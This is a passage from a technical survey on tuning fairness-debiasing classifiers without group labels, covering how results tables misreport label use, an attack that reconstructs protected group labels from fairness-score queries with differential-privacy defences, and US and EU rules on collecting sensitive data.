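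They state that they used no group labels for tuning or model selection. They removed every example with a negative score instead of searching for the best number to remove. They also fixed the split so that the worse-performing group held 35% of each class, although men are only 6% of the blond faces in CelebA. The table compares the result with the version of their method that uses true group labels for the validation set.

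| Task | Standard training | Auto-D3M | D3M with validation group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 57.9% | 81.0% | 87.2% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 45.9% | 83.8% | 90.0% |
| CelebA, age | 56.7% | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| MultiNLI | 67.2% | 75.0% | 76.0% |

Knowing which groups to look for influenced the MultiNLI figure, even though no score used a group label. The known shortcut in that dataset is the presence of negation words. According to a footnote, Jain and colleagues picked the component "by inspection" because it separated examples with and without negation.

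*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) avoids assigning examples to groups. The method freezes a standard model and replaces its last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each has a reference point for every class and gives the highest score to the class whose point is closest to the input's representation. A penalty keeps the points for the same class different across classifiers, so that the classifiers learn different features. The ensemble averages their predictions.

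To and colleagues fit these classifiers on class-balanced samples from the validation set. The ensemble reached 94.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with or without group labels, probably because the Waterbirds validation set is already balanced by group. On CelebA, where the validation set is skewed, group labels raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.3%.

It is unclear how To and colleagues tuned the label-free version. They describe tuning the penalty strength and a temperature by worst-group accuracy on part of the validation set, and give no separate rule for the label-free experiments. They may have followed Yang and colleagues, whose data splits they use and whose benchmark replaces worst-group accuracy with worst-class accuracy when group labels are missing. If they used true groups instead, the label-free results depended on group labels. The effect is probably small, since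 varying the two settings widely changed performance by only one or two percent on Waterbirds and MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs.

In 2026, *Bias In, Bias Out?* returned to a first model's predictions as substitute labels, with the stopping point borrowed from the JTT paper.

### Groups that the inference misses

A biased classifier learns whichever shortcut is easiest, and this may have nothing to do with the people a developer is worried about. uLA's classifier also predicts only classes, so it can reveal a group only if that group is more common in some classes than in others. In MIMICNotes, for example, one of Yang and colleagues' datasets, the task is to predict from hospital notes whether a patient will die, and death is almost unrelated to gender. If a model performed worse for women for some other reason, dividing the notes by predicted mortality would not separate the women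 from the men.

A dataset may also contain several shortcuts. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature increased its reliance on another, and they acknowledge that their benchmark covers only one at a time. A score based on a single inferred grouping could favour models that have replaced one shortcut with another.

Jain and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee good worst-group accuracy without some assumption about what counts as a group. If a classifier makes at least one mistake, its mistakes can be defined as a group, and its accuracy on that group is zero. They argue that the groups people care about usually have structure, and they assume that a model's predictions on such a group depend on different training examples than its predictions on everyone else. This difference makes the group detectable.

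Tuning with true labels has a similar limitation, because it protects only the groups that someone thought to annotate. On ImageNet, which has no group labels, Auto-D3M's first step split photographs of tench, a type of fish, by whether they included people, a distinction few developers would have annotated in advance. Inferred groups are therefore useful for finding unknown failures, but a developer with a particular demographic group in mind cannot be sure that the inference has found it.

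Dividing the validation set into groups cannot help with combinations the set does not contain. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this case with photographs of objects in six shapes and six colours, where each shape appeared in only some of the colours during training and validation. With three colours per shape, uLA classified 80.5% of a balanced test set correctly, against 47.7% for standard training. They attribute the gain to the pretraining. The results were very different when the correction used the true colours instead of the inferred groups, which they take as a sign that the biased classifier had not recovered the colours.

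### One stand-in for training and validation

uLA's biased classifier shapes the model and also judges it, so an error in the inferred groups can go unnoticed. If the classifier misses a group, the correction does not protect that group in training, and the validation score does not show the harm.

The hyper-parameter search makes this worse. The biased classifier's training time is one of the settings being tuned, so each configuration is scored on groups from its own biased classifier. Suppose one configuration produces a classifier whose mistakes are random. Its cells are then random samples of each class, and the shortcut model from the earlier example would score about 94.8% on them. The debiased model scored 84.5% on cells that isolated the exceptions. A search that compared these two scores would select the shortcut model.

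The experiments suggest that this did not happen on the benchmarks. Tsirigotis and colleagues measured their final models with true group labels, and the correlation of 0.82 comes from a search in which the configurations varied. When they tuned with group labels on CelebA and the corrupted photographs, using true groups instead of inferred ones in the training correction made little difference. All these checks required group labels, so a developer whose new dataset lacks them could not repeat the checks.

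Bardenhagen and colleagues' design avoids part of the problem without using group labels. They fix the biased models before tuning the second stage, so every candidate is evaluated on the same inferred groups and none can score higher by changing them to easier ones. The groups can still be wrong, since the same kind of first-stage model infers them for both training and validation.

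## What published comparisons say about the labels used in tuning

Readers mostly encounter debiasing methods in results tables, which list worst-group accuracies beside ticks and crosses showing whether each method uses group labels. Readers rely on these marks to judge which scores are fair to compare. If researchers omit or misreport the labels used in tuning, readers can mistake a score that depended on group labels for one that did not.

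### What the columns record

Some tables have a single column for group labels, which covers only the training set. Liu and colleagues used this format in the JTT paper, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used it in their 2021 comparison of seven methods. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues emphasize in their text that every method needed a validation set with group labels, but a row copied from their table omits this requirement.

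Tables in later papers often have separate columns for training and validation labels. This is clearer, but a tick for validation labels can stand for very different uses. JTT needs them only to choose settings. D3M uses them to select which training examples to remove. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer, uses them both to fit that layer and to tune its settings. Jain and colleagues mark DFR with an asterisk for this reason.

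Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give a more detailed list of 20 methods. Besides the two label columns, it includes the number of hyper-parameters that each method adds to standard training: two for JTT, four for uLA and none for TAB. But the list shows what a method needs, which may differ from what was used to get a particular score. JTT has a tick for validation labels, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tuned it by overall accuracy in their own experiments, so the tick would be wrong for their JTT score of 44.5% on Waterbirds.

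### JTT's scores in later tables

JTT's scores of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA came from tuning on group-labelled validation data. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeats both scores but appears to mark JTT as using no group labels in either training or validation. It marks JTT the same way in a second table, on chest X-rays. Other researchers who list JTT record that it used group labels in validation.

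| Source of the table | JTT on Waterbirds | JTT on CelebA | Validation labels, according to the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.7% | 81.1% | No column |
| Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | 85.6% | 75.6% | No column |
| Tsirigotis and colleagues | 86.0% | 81.1% | Used |
| Jain and colleagues | 63.6% | 81.6% | Used |
| Li and colleagues | 86.7% | 81.1% | Not used |
| *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* | 86.7% | 81.1% | Used |

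Orgad and Belinkov, who reran JTT on text for the BLIND study, also state that its tuning used group labels.

Li and colleagues seem to make the opposite mistake with uLA, which they mark as using validation labels even though it tunes on inferred groups. This favors their own method, which has 84.3% on CelebA, by excluding uLA's 86.5% from the results for label-free methods. Marking JTT as label-free puts their method at a disadvantage, because it is then compared with a stronger rival than it should be.

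Two scores may not be comparable even when the labels are marked correctly. Jain and colleagues list JTT at 63.6% on Waterbirds, 23 points below the original result, with the same entry for labels. They also list group DRO at 72.5%, down from 91.4% in the original, so the most likely explanation is that they trained their models differently.

Results can also change when they are copied from one paper to another. Tsirigotis and colleagues credit their JTT and Learning from Failure rows to the JTT paper, but they list 86.0% and 75.2% on Waterbirds, while that paper gives 86.7% and 78.0%. They may have used an earlier version of it.

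### The disputed standard-training baseline

The uLA paper lists standard training in two rows. The row with crosses for both training and validation labels gives worst-group accuracies of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The row with a tick for validation labels gives 86.7% and 77.8%.

The first row's marks are wrong. Its two overall accuracies, 97.3% and 95.6%, also match the JTT paper, so the whole row almost certainly comes from there. Liu and colleagues state that they tuned every method, including standard training, by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and used the same score to decide when to stop training. Li and colleagues repeat the two scores, again with crosses in both columns.

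The figures are still low for a model tuned with group labels, because the search was narrow. Liu and colleagues tried three combinations of learning rate and regularisation strength on each image dataset. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues drew 50 random combinations from a wider range that also included batch size, and reached 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA.

The CelebA results show how much omitting one hyper-parameter combination from a search can matter. Both teams fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and selected a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 128, but their worst-group accuracies differed by more than 32 points. The main recorded difference in their settings is the regularisation strength, which was 0.0001 for Liu and colleagues and 0.1 for Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. The JTT search on CelebA never paired a regularisation strength of 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.0001.

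Tsirigotis and colleagues credit their second row to the 2021 workshop paper by Bardenhagen and colleagues. The two figures do not appear in that paper's abstract or in the text of its poster, and the uLA table gives no search ranges for them. The row is still plausible, even though its Waterbirds figure equals JTT's published score, which might suggest a copying error. Its overall accuracy on Waterbirds, 97.6%, is well above JTT's 93.3%, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, whose documented search is better evidence, report results within two points of the row's figures on both datasets.

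Comparing a label-free method with the wrong baseline can make it look worse than it is. On Waterbirds, uLA's 86.1% is 13.5 points above the 72.6% baseline, but 26 points above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got from standard training with conventional settings. The baselines differ less on CelebA, where their standard model reached 41.1% and the one in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* reached 43.4%.

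### How much labelled tuning supplies on its own

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues provide the cleanest estimate because they selected hyper-parameters from the same kind of search twice, once by worst-group accuracy and once by overall accuracy. The figures below are worst-group accuracies on the test sets, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The last column subtracts the drops they report.

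| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6% | 45.2% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

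Subsampling discards examples from the larger classes or groups until all are the same size.

Going from standard training tuned without group labels to JTT tuned with them raises the average from 57.9% to 74.1%, a gain of 16.2 points. Tuning standard training with group labels, without any debiasing, yields 15.6 of those points. Every method selected with group labels did better than every method selected without them, even the three that had group labels for every training example.

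Much of the benefit comes from regularisation and early stopping. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues limited themselves to weakly regularised models without early stopping, standard training lost 9.4 points even with a labelled validation set.

The wider search almost eliminated JTT's advantage over standard training. JTT closed 9% of the gap between standard training and group DRO, compared with about three-quarters in its own paper. It matched standard training on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and was four points behind on CelebA, where its results varied widely between runs. It was 6.5 points ahead on CivilComments, but class reweighting did about as well there using only class labels.

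This comparison may be somewhat unfair to JTT, because it had six settings to tune while standard training had four, and both got 50 draws. The values in the last column are probably too high for every method, because the supplied Waterbirds validation set is group-balanced.

Labelled tuning also does not explain every method's gain. Group DRO still scores seven points above standard training when both use the same selection rule. On CelebA, Tsirigotis and colleagues list scores for logit correction and uLA that are about eight and seven points, respectively, above the best-documented result for standard training.

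### The case for tuning with group labels

One advantage of tuning with group labels, as Liu and colleagues pointed out, is that it takes less labelling than training with them. Labelling only the validation set saves four-fifths of the work on Waterbirds and almost nine-tenths on CelebA. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) openly assumes a small group-labelled validation set to tune its SELF method, "following previous work", and reports that the method still works with 1% of those labels.

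A shared selection criterion also makes training methods easier to compare. If one team selects by overall accuracy and another by worst-group accuracy, a difference in their results may come from the selection rule. Giving every method the same labelled validation set and the same number of trials removes this source of difference. It also shows what each method can achieve under good settings, which is a sensible thing to ask when studying why a method works.

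However, the ranking under this criterion may not hold for a developer without labels. In the 2021 comparison, selecting by overall accuracy lowered the score of group subsampling by 10.4 points and that of class subsampling by 24.4. JTT fell from just above standard training to 3.5 points below it, and group subsampling overtook group DRO.

The claim to use no group labels in training can be accurate, as it is for JTT. Such a method suits a developer who can label a thousand examples but not a hundred thousand.

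The claim becomes misleading when it omits the word "training", or when a table places the method beside others that use no group labels at all. It also misleads when the method is motivated by data that nobody can label. Bardenhagen and colleagues give ethnicity and sexual orientation as examples of attributes for which group labels are sometimes impossible to collect. A smaller validation set does not help when the attribute cannot be labelled or the shortcut is unknown.

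If researchers tune a new method thoroughly with group labels but try only a few settings for standard training, readers will also credit the new method with gains that came from tuning. A tick in the validation column for both methods would not show this difference in tuning.

### What a full statement would list

A full statement of group-label use would cover training, hyper-parameter selection, early stopping and construction of the validation set, as well as any settings taken from earlier work that used such labels.

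Labels used in tuning are easiest to overlook when settings are reused. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* describes a method that suppresses suspected shortcuts inside a finished network, and its comparison table lists the method's use of bias labels as "none". On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%. But the researchers used masks separating the birds from their backgrounds to study different settings and to justify the score above which a feature counts as a shortcut. They then reused the Waterbirds settings on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. The CelebA result is better evidence for label-free use, since the settings came from a different dataset with a different shortcut.

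Here is the full statement for the published Waterbirds scores of JTT and uLA:

| Where labels can enter | JTT, 86.7% | uLA, 86.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No group labels | No group labels; groups inferred from a biased classifier |
| Selection of hyper-parameters | Worst-group accuracy with true group labels | Lowest accuracy across the inferred groups |
| Early stopping | Worst-group accuracy with true group labels | Lowest accuracy across the inferred groups |
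| Construction of the validation set | Balanced using true group labels | Balanced using true group labels |
| Inherited settings | Three combinations of learning rate and regularisation strength from Sagawa and colleagues' study of group DRO | A network pretrained on ImageNet, following earlier studies |

Tsirigotis and colleagues give uLA crosses for both training and validation labels. Those crosses are correct for what the method computes, but they omit the balanced validation set. uLA's CelebA score instead uses the original, unbalanced split. The validation set should therefore be stated for each score, because one entry per method would hide this difference.

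## How fairness scores can reveal individuals' group labels to developers

In *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2023) showed that developers who receive only fairness scores can work out individuals' group labels from them.

### Developers and the compliance team

Hamman and colleagues consider a setting where developers train classifiers without group labels and a compliance team holds the labels for auditing. The developers submit a model, the team computes a fairness metric on a fixed set of people, and the developers use the result to decide whether to keep the model. The paper's term for this set is "test dataset", but choosing models by its scores makes it a validation set. Every configuration the developers try is a query to the compliance team, and with early stopping, every epoch can be one too.

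The developers lack only each person's group label. They can see each person's data and true class, so they know exactly what each model predicts for each person.

The main metric in the study is the statistical parity gap, the difference between two groups' average outcomes:

$$\text{SP}(f)=\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{j:\,g_j=1}f(x_j)\;-\;\frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{j:\,g_j=0}f(x_j)$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the sizes of the two groups, and $f(x_j)$ is either a decision, 1 if the model accepts person $j$ and 0 if it rejects them, or a probability between 0 and 1. If a model accepts 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15.

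### An example with five people

Suppose people 1, 2 and 3 belong to group 1, and people 4 and 5 belong to group 0. The developer doesn't know this and submits three models.

| Model | People accepted | Gap | Change from first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 4 | 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 | |
| Second | 1, 2 and 4 | 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 | +1/3 |
| Third | 1, 4 and 5 | 1/3 − 2/2 = −2/3 | −1/2 |

The second model differs from the first only in accepting person 2. The gap rises, so person 2 must be in group 1. The third model differs from the first only in accepting person 5, and the gap falls, so person 5 must be in group 0. The size of each change also reveals how many people are in that person's group, three in one case and two in the other.

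A single query reveals a person's group if the model accepts only that person, because the sign of the fairness gap then shows which group they belong to. Such a model would look suspicious. A developer could avoid suspicion by instead querying two models that differ in one prediction, since their accuracies are almost the same.

### Identifying everyone

Each score gives a linear equation. Every person has an unknown value, $1/N_1$ in group 1 and $-1/N_0$ in group 0, and the gap is the sum of these values weighted by the model's predictions. Hamman and colleagues prove that exact scores for $n$ models reveal the groups of all $n$ people if the models' predictions are linearly independent, meaning that no model's list of predictions is a weighted sum of the others'. A developer can meet this condition by training one good model and submitting variants that each change the prediction for a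 different person.

Their second main result requires far fewer queries when one group is small. Suppose 10 people out of 100 belong to group 0. The developer first calculates the score that would result if everyone were in group 1, then subtracts it from the actual score. The difference depends on a list of 100 unknown values, of which 90 are zero. Compressed sensing is a technique for recovering such mostly-zero lists from fewer equations than unknowns. It picks the list that fits the scores with the smallest total absolute value. This works if the models' predictions vary randomly enough that different small sets of people produce clearly different scores.

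The number of queries needed is then of the order

$$m=O\big(N_0\log(n/N_0)\big)$$

where $N_0$ is the size of the smaller group. With 10 people in that group, $N_0\ln(n/N_0)$ is about 23 for a dataset of 100 and 69 for a dataset of 10,000. A hundred times as many people requires only about three times as many queries. The actual number also includes a constant that the theorem leaves open.

Hamman and colleagues tested the attack on the Adult dataset, where a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They used race as the group label and kept only White and Black people, 10.4% of whom were Black. They created the models by training one classifier and adding random amounts between −0.1 and 0.1 to its predicted probabilities.

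Leakage is the share of labels recovered correctly, averaged over the two groups, so random guessing gives about 50%. For 100 people, 25 exact fairness scores gave 63% leakage and 40 gave 100%. For 1,000 people, 300 scores gave 79% and 400 gave 100%. The 40 models had an average accuracy of 86.23%, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point. A compliance team looking only at accuracy could mistake them for the results of an ordinary hyper-parameter search.

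### Absolute gaps and other metrics

A compliance team might return only the size of the gap and hide its sign. In the five-person example, a model that accepts one person would then score 1/3 or 1/2. The developer can still sort everyone into two groups but may not know which is which. Knowing one person's group, or which group is smaller, would tell them. If the groups are the same size, the developer can submit a model that accepts two people, which scores zero if they belong to different groups and above zero if they belong to the same one.

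The equal opportunity gap, also called the true-positive-rate gap, counts only people whose true class is positive. In a lending dataset, it might reveal the group labels of people who repaid their loans, but not of those who defaulted. Using a separate gap for every class removes this protection. On Bias in Bios, the gaps for all 28 occupations would together cover everyone.

Worst-group accuracy reveals less about individuals' group labels because it is a minimum across groups, but it can still reveal them. When a dataset is large and one group clearly has the lowest accuracy, a developer can change one person's prediction from right to wrong and check whether the score falls. If it does, that person almost certainly belongs to that group.

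### Deliberate probing and honest tuning

The attacks above use models designed to extract labels. A developer who only wants a fairer model would normally learn much less, depending on what the compliance team returns. The table gives upper limits on this information for a search over 20 settings, the size of BLIND's grid.

| What the compliance team returns | Most information it can convey |
|---|---|
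| The winner only | log₂ 20, about 4.3 bits |
| Pass or fail for each setting | 20 bits |
| The full ranking | log₂ 20!, about 61 bits |
| Each gap, rounded to three decimal places | About 219 bits |
| Each exact gap | 20 equations |

If 500 people out of 5,000 belong to the smaller group, there are about $2^{2339}$ ways to assign the labels, so identifying everyone takes about 2,339 bits of information. When a model either accepts or rejects each person, the developer can work out from its exact gap how many of the accepted people belong to each group. The number from the smaller group has at most 501 possible values, so each score provides just under 9 bits at most. The developer would need at least 261 exact scores to identify everyone, even if every score were as informative as possible.

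Scores from honest tuning reveal much less than that. The models usually agree about most people, and no score can distinguish two people whom every model treats alike. If the models output probabilities, each exact score can carry more information, but 20 scores still give only 20 equations for thousands of unknown values. Compressed sensing helps only if the smaller group is tiny or there are many more queries, and it relies on random variation that an ordinary hyper-parameter search does not supply.

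Ordinary tuning can still reveal a few people's group labels. Late in training, two successive epochs may differ in only a handful of predictions. Suppose that in the dataset of 5,000 the later model accepts three more people and rejects nobody new. If the gap falls by 0.006, or 3/500, all three belong to the smaller group. Early stopping creates many such pairs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues searched about 18,000 combinations of settings and epoch on one dataset, whereas the Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images. A developer who ran a search of that size through a compliance team could receive more scores than there are people in the dataset.

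Rounding does not reliably prevent this. In the same dataset, accepting one more person from the smaller group lowers the gap by 0.002, which is visible at three decimal places. Accepting one more from the larger group raises it by only about 0.0002, which rounding usually hides, so the developer can tell which group the person belongs to.

Telling the developer only which model is fairest limits how much they learn in total, but it can still reveal a particular person's group label. Suppose a model accepts a higher share of the larger group, and the developer submits a second version that accepts one more person. The gap in acceptance rates narrows if that person is in the smaller group and widens otherwise, so the developer can infer the person's group from which version is chosen. A malicious developer could repeat this for one person after another.

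A developer may also combine fairness scores with other data. Hamman and colleagues give the example of working hours, which may correlate with gender. They distinguish inferring a label from such features, which doesn't use the protected data, from extracting it through queries, which does. A developer who did both could identify labels more accurately than with either method alone.

Models can also reveal group labels without any fairness score. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, trained more than 400 image classifiers and tried to infer people's sensitive attributes from them. Existing attacks worked less well on models trained for fairness than on biased ones, but comparing a fair model's predictions with those of the original biased model made the attacks more successful. A developer who has tuned a debiasing method has both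 kinds of model to compare.

### Adding noise to the scores

Hamman and colleagues' defence is to add random noise to every score before returning it. They use differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's label can affect what the developer sees. Let $A$ and $A'$ be two lists of group labels that differ for one person. A noisy scoring method $M$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers $\tau$,

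$$\Pr[M(A)\in\tau]\;\le\;e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(A')\in\tau]$$

A smaller $\epsilon$ gives stronger privacy and requires more noise. The amount of noise also depends on sensitivity, which is how far the scores can move when one label changes. With 90 people in one group and 10 in the other, changing one label moves a fairness gap by at most about 0.11. In the worst possible dataset, where the smaller group has only two people, changing one label can move the gap by slightly more than a half.

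The standard Laplace mechanism sets the noise for that worst case, which can swamp the scores. Basing the noise only on the actual dataset would be more accurate, but the noise level could then give away information about the labels. Smooth sensitivity is a compromise. It considers every possible list of labels but gives less weight to those that differ more from the real one. For $m$ queries, with $N_0$ as the smaller group, it is

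$$\Delta=\max\left(\frac{m}{N_1+1}+\frac{m}{N_0},\ \ e^{-\epsilon(N_0-2)/(6m)}\Big(\frac{m}{n-1}+\frac{m}{2}\Big)\right)$$

The compliance team multiplies $6\Delta/\epsilon$ by a random draw from a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and adds the result to each score. Since $\Delta$ grows with $m$, every extra setting in a search makes all the scores noisier.

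The next table gives the results on the Adult dataset. Without noise, leakage was 100% in both experiments.

| People and queries | $\epsilon$ | Average error, smooth sensitivity | Average error, Laplace | Leakage, smooth sensitivity | Leakage, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 40 | 5 | 0.078 | 0.660 | 55% | 57% |
| 100 and 40 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.237 | 49% | 43% |
| 100 and 40 | 100 | 0.0007 | 0.028 | 67% | 47% |
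| 1,000 and 400 | 5 | 0.140 | 0.893 | 52% | 49% |
| 1,000 and 400 | 10 | 0.042 | 0.216 | 52% | 52% |
| 1,000 and 400 | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.054 | 55% | 49% |

Smooth sensitivity gave much smaller errors than the Laplace mechanism, and leakage mostly stayed close to chance. With 100 people, small differences in leakage mean little because one person in the smaller group accounts for about five points.

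Hamman and colleagues also plot the results for 100 people at $\epsilon=100$ and conclude that the method prevents leakage. This setting guarantees almost nothing, because it allows one person's label to change the probability of an answer by a factor of $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. The 67% leakage in the table is also well above chance. Even at $\epsilon=5$, the factor is 148, which in the worst case is enough to raise a developer's certainty about someone's group from 50% to 99%.

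Low leakage in these experiments is weaker evidence than a strong guarantee would be, because the experiments test only one attack. That attack looks for labels that fit the scores exactly, but the true labels no longer do once noise is added. A developer who knew about the noise could use a method that tolerates small mismatches.

The reported errors are also too small for the published formula. With 90 and 10 people, 40 queries and $\epsilon=100$, $\Delta$ is about 4.4, so the noise scale is 0.27. Half of all Cauchy draws have an absolute value greater than the scale, so half the scores should be wrong by more than 0.27. The reported average error is 0.00074. Either the experiments used much less noise than the formula requires, in which case the stated privacy guarantee does not hold, or the reported average measures something other than the typical size of an error.

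The formulas also change the comparison with the Laplace mechanism. For the 100 people, Laplace noise would have a scale of 0.20, making it more accurate than smooth sensitivity. For 1,000 people, 400 queries and $\epsilon=100$, the scales are about 0.26 for smooth sensitivity and 2.0 for Laplace. Smooth sensitivity is therefore more accurate only when the smaller group has enough people.

Small groups are a problem in the simulations too, with less accurate scores and weaker protection. With 1,000 artificial people and $\epsilon=100$, the average error was 0.083 and leakage was 71% when the smaller group had 10 members. When it had 100, the error was 0.031 and leakage was 56%.

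### Ranking close settings with noisy scores

A developer who is tuning does not need accurate scores, only the right order. If two settings have gaps that differ by $d$, and each score carries Cauchy noise of scale $s$, the probability of ranking them correctly is

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{d}{2s}$$

The table applies this to a search over 20 settings with $\epsilon=5$, where the smaller group is a tenth of the dataset and two gaps differ by 0.02. The noise follows the published formula.

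| People in the dataset | People in the smaller group | Scale of the noise | Chance of ranking the two settings correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.27 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.027 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.0027 | 92% |

With 1,000 people, the ranking is little better than chance. Choosing the best of all 20 settings is even harder, because the heavy tails of the Cauchy distribution regularly produce extreme scores. Noisy scores could rank close settings well if the much smaller errors reported for Adult were achievable at the stated level of privacy, but the formula does not support errors that small.

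The compliance team could instead add noise, choose the winner itself and keep the scores secret. By standard results in differential privacy, announcing one winner requires much less noise than releasing every score. The team could also score the models on people whose data the developers cannot see, so that the developers do not know whom each model accepts. Hamman and colleagues mention this option but warn that a different dataset may not represent the population the model was trained for.

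### US rules on collecting group labels

There are both privacy and legal reasons to keep group labels from developers. Labels such as race are sensitive, and *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that storing them to measure fairness exposes people to ordinary data breaches. In the United States, the strictest legal limits on these labels apply to lending.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau administers Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bars lenders from asking credit applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with limited exceptions. Lenders must collect some of this information for loans secured by the applicant's home, and many must collect it about the owners of small businesses. Lenders may also ask for it to test their own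 compliance with the act, if they tell applicants that answering is optional. Group labels may therefore exist for mortgages but be missing for credit cards or car loans.

The separation that Hamman and colleagues describe is stricter than the corresponding rule for small-business loans. The CFPB's *§ 1002.108 Firewall* generally bars employees who decide on an application from seeing the owners' answers about ethnicity, race and sex. Under the official commentary, designing or programming computer systems does not count as deciding on an application, so the firewall does not cover a developer who only builds the model. The CFPB's (2026) revision of its small-business rules removed LGBTQI+ ownership from the data to be collected but kept the reference to the firewall.

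Another change in 2026 weakened the legal reason for measuring differences between groups. Regulation B had long included an effects test, which could make a lending practice unlawful for its discriminatory effect even without intent. In April, the CFPB issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, that removed this test effective 21 July, according to the Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Fair-housing and consumer groups and two analytics companies are challenging the rule in court, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The rule applies in the meantime, and lenders still may not ask most applicants about race.

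The rule on requests for information covers what a lender asks applicants but does not address a developer who calculates someone's race from fairness scores. Hamman and colleagues ask whether answering enough queries to make this possible would violate regulations, but do not answer the question.

### The EU provision on sensitive data

European Union law permits some use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally gave this permission to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to assess creditworthiness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

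The permission covers "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not gender or age. Processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures.
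- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls and with documentation.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why processing the data was strictly necessary.

The permission already applies, so providers can look for bias while they prepare for the main requirements for high-risk systems, which start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 4a does not require providers of other systems to look for bias.

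The regulation does not mention fairness scores, but the attacks are relevant to its conditions. If developers without authorisation can reconstruct people's ethnic origin from the scores, restricting access to the original file does not keep the labels confidential. A compliance team would also have to control the queries, for example by limiting their number or adding noise to the scores.

The first condition also makes the quality of label-free tuning legally relevant. If an accuracy floor or inferred groups could correct a bias as effectively as true labels, an organisation would find it harder to argue that it needs those labels. Liu and colleagues and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues measured large losses when they selected models without group labels, which supports the argument that the labels are needed, at least for methods and datasets like theirs.

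## Small annotated sets for tuning and for audit

A developer who can obtain some group labels may label only a small sample and disclose this. The developer can use the sample to help choose a model, or as an audit set to measure the finished model's accuracy in each group. How useful the sample is depends mostly on how many examples it contains from the rarest group.

### JTT with smaller validation sets

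Liu and colleagues tested how few validation labels JTT needs. They cut the Waterbirds and CelebA validation sets to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of their size, and tuned JTT by worst-group accuracy on what remained. The table gives the test scores and the approximate number of validation images from the rarest group, assuming that each group's share stayed the same after the cuts.

| Validation set | Waterbirds images | Waterbirds on land | Worst-group accuracy | CelebA images | Blond men | Worst-group accuracy |
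|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,199 | 133 | 86.7% | about 19,900 | 182 | 81.1% |
| One-fifth | 240 | 27 | 84.0% | about 4,000 | 36 | 81.1% |
| One-tenth | 119 | 13 | 86.9% | about 2,000 | 18 | 81.1% |
| One-twentieth | 60 | 7 | 76.0% | 993 | 9 | 82.2% |

On CelebA, shrinking the annotated set did not lower the score. The identical score at three sizes suggests that the same configuration was selected each time, and the rise to 82.2% means that two more of the 180 blond men in the test set were classified correctly. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images worked as well as 1,199, but using only 60 lowered the score by more than ten points. The paper's caption attributes this drop to CelebA, but the figures beneath it show it on Waterbirds. The paper gives one score per size, so the 76.0% with 60 images could be typical of such a small set or the result of an unlucky draw.

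The usefulness of the 119 images also depends partly on the balance of the Waterbirds validation set, because a sample of the same size drawn at the training proportions would include only one or two waterbirds on land. CelebA is the more realistic case, where 993 labeled images include about nine blond men.

A few examples can be enough for tuning because it only has to rank the candidates correctly, and JTT's candidates differ greatly. Suppose two candidates have true worst-group accuracies of 86.7% and 62.5%, which are JTT's Waterbirds scores when tuned with and without group labels. With thirteen examples, the better one will rank first about nine times in ten. If the true accuracies are 85% and 80%, it will rank first only about six times in ten, counting a tie as half a win.

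### How many examples a group needs

For a group with $n$ examples and true accuracy $p$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

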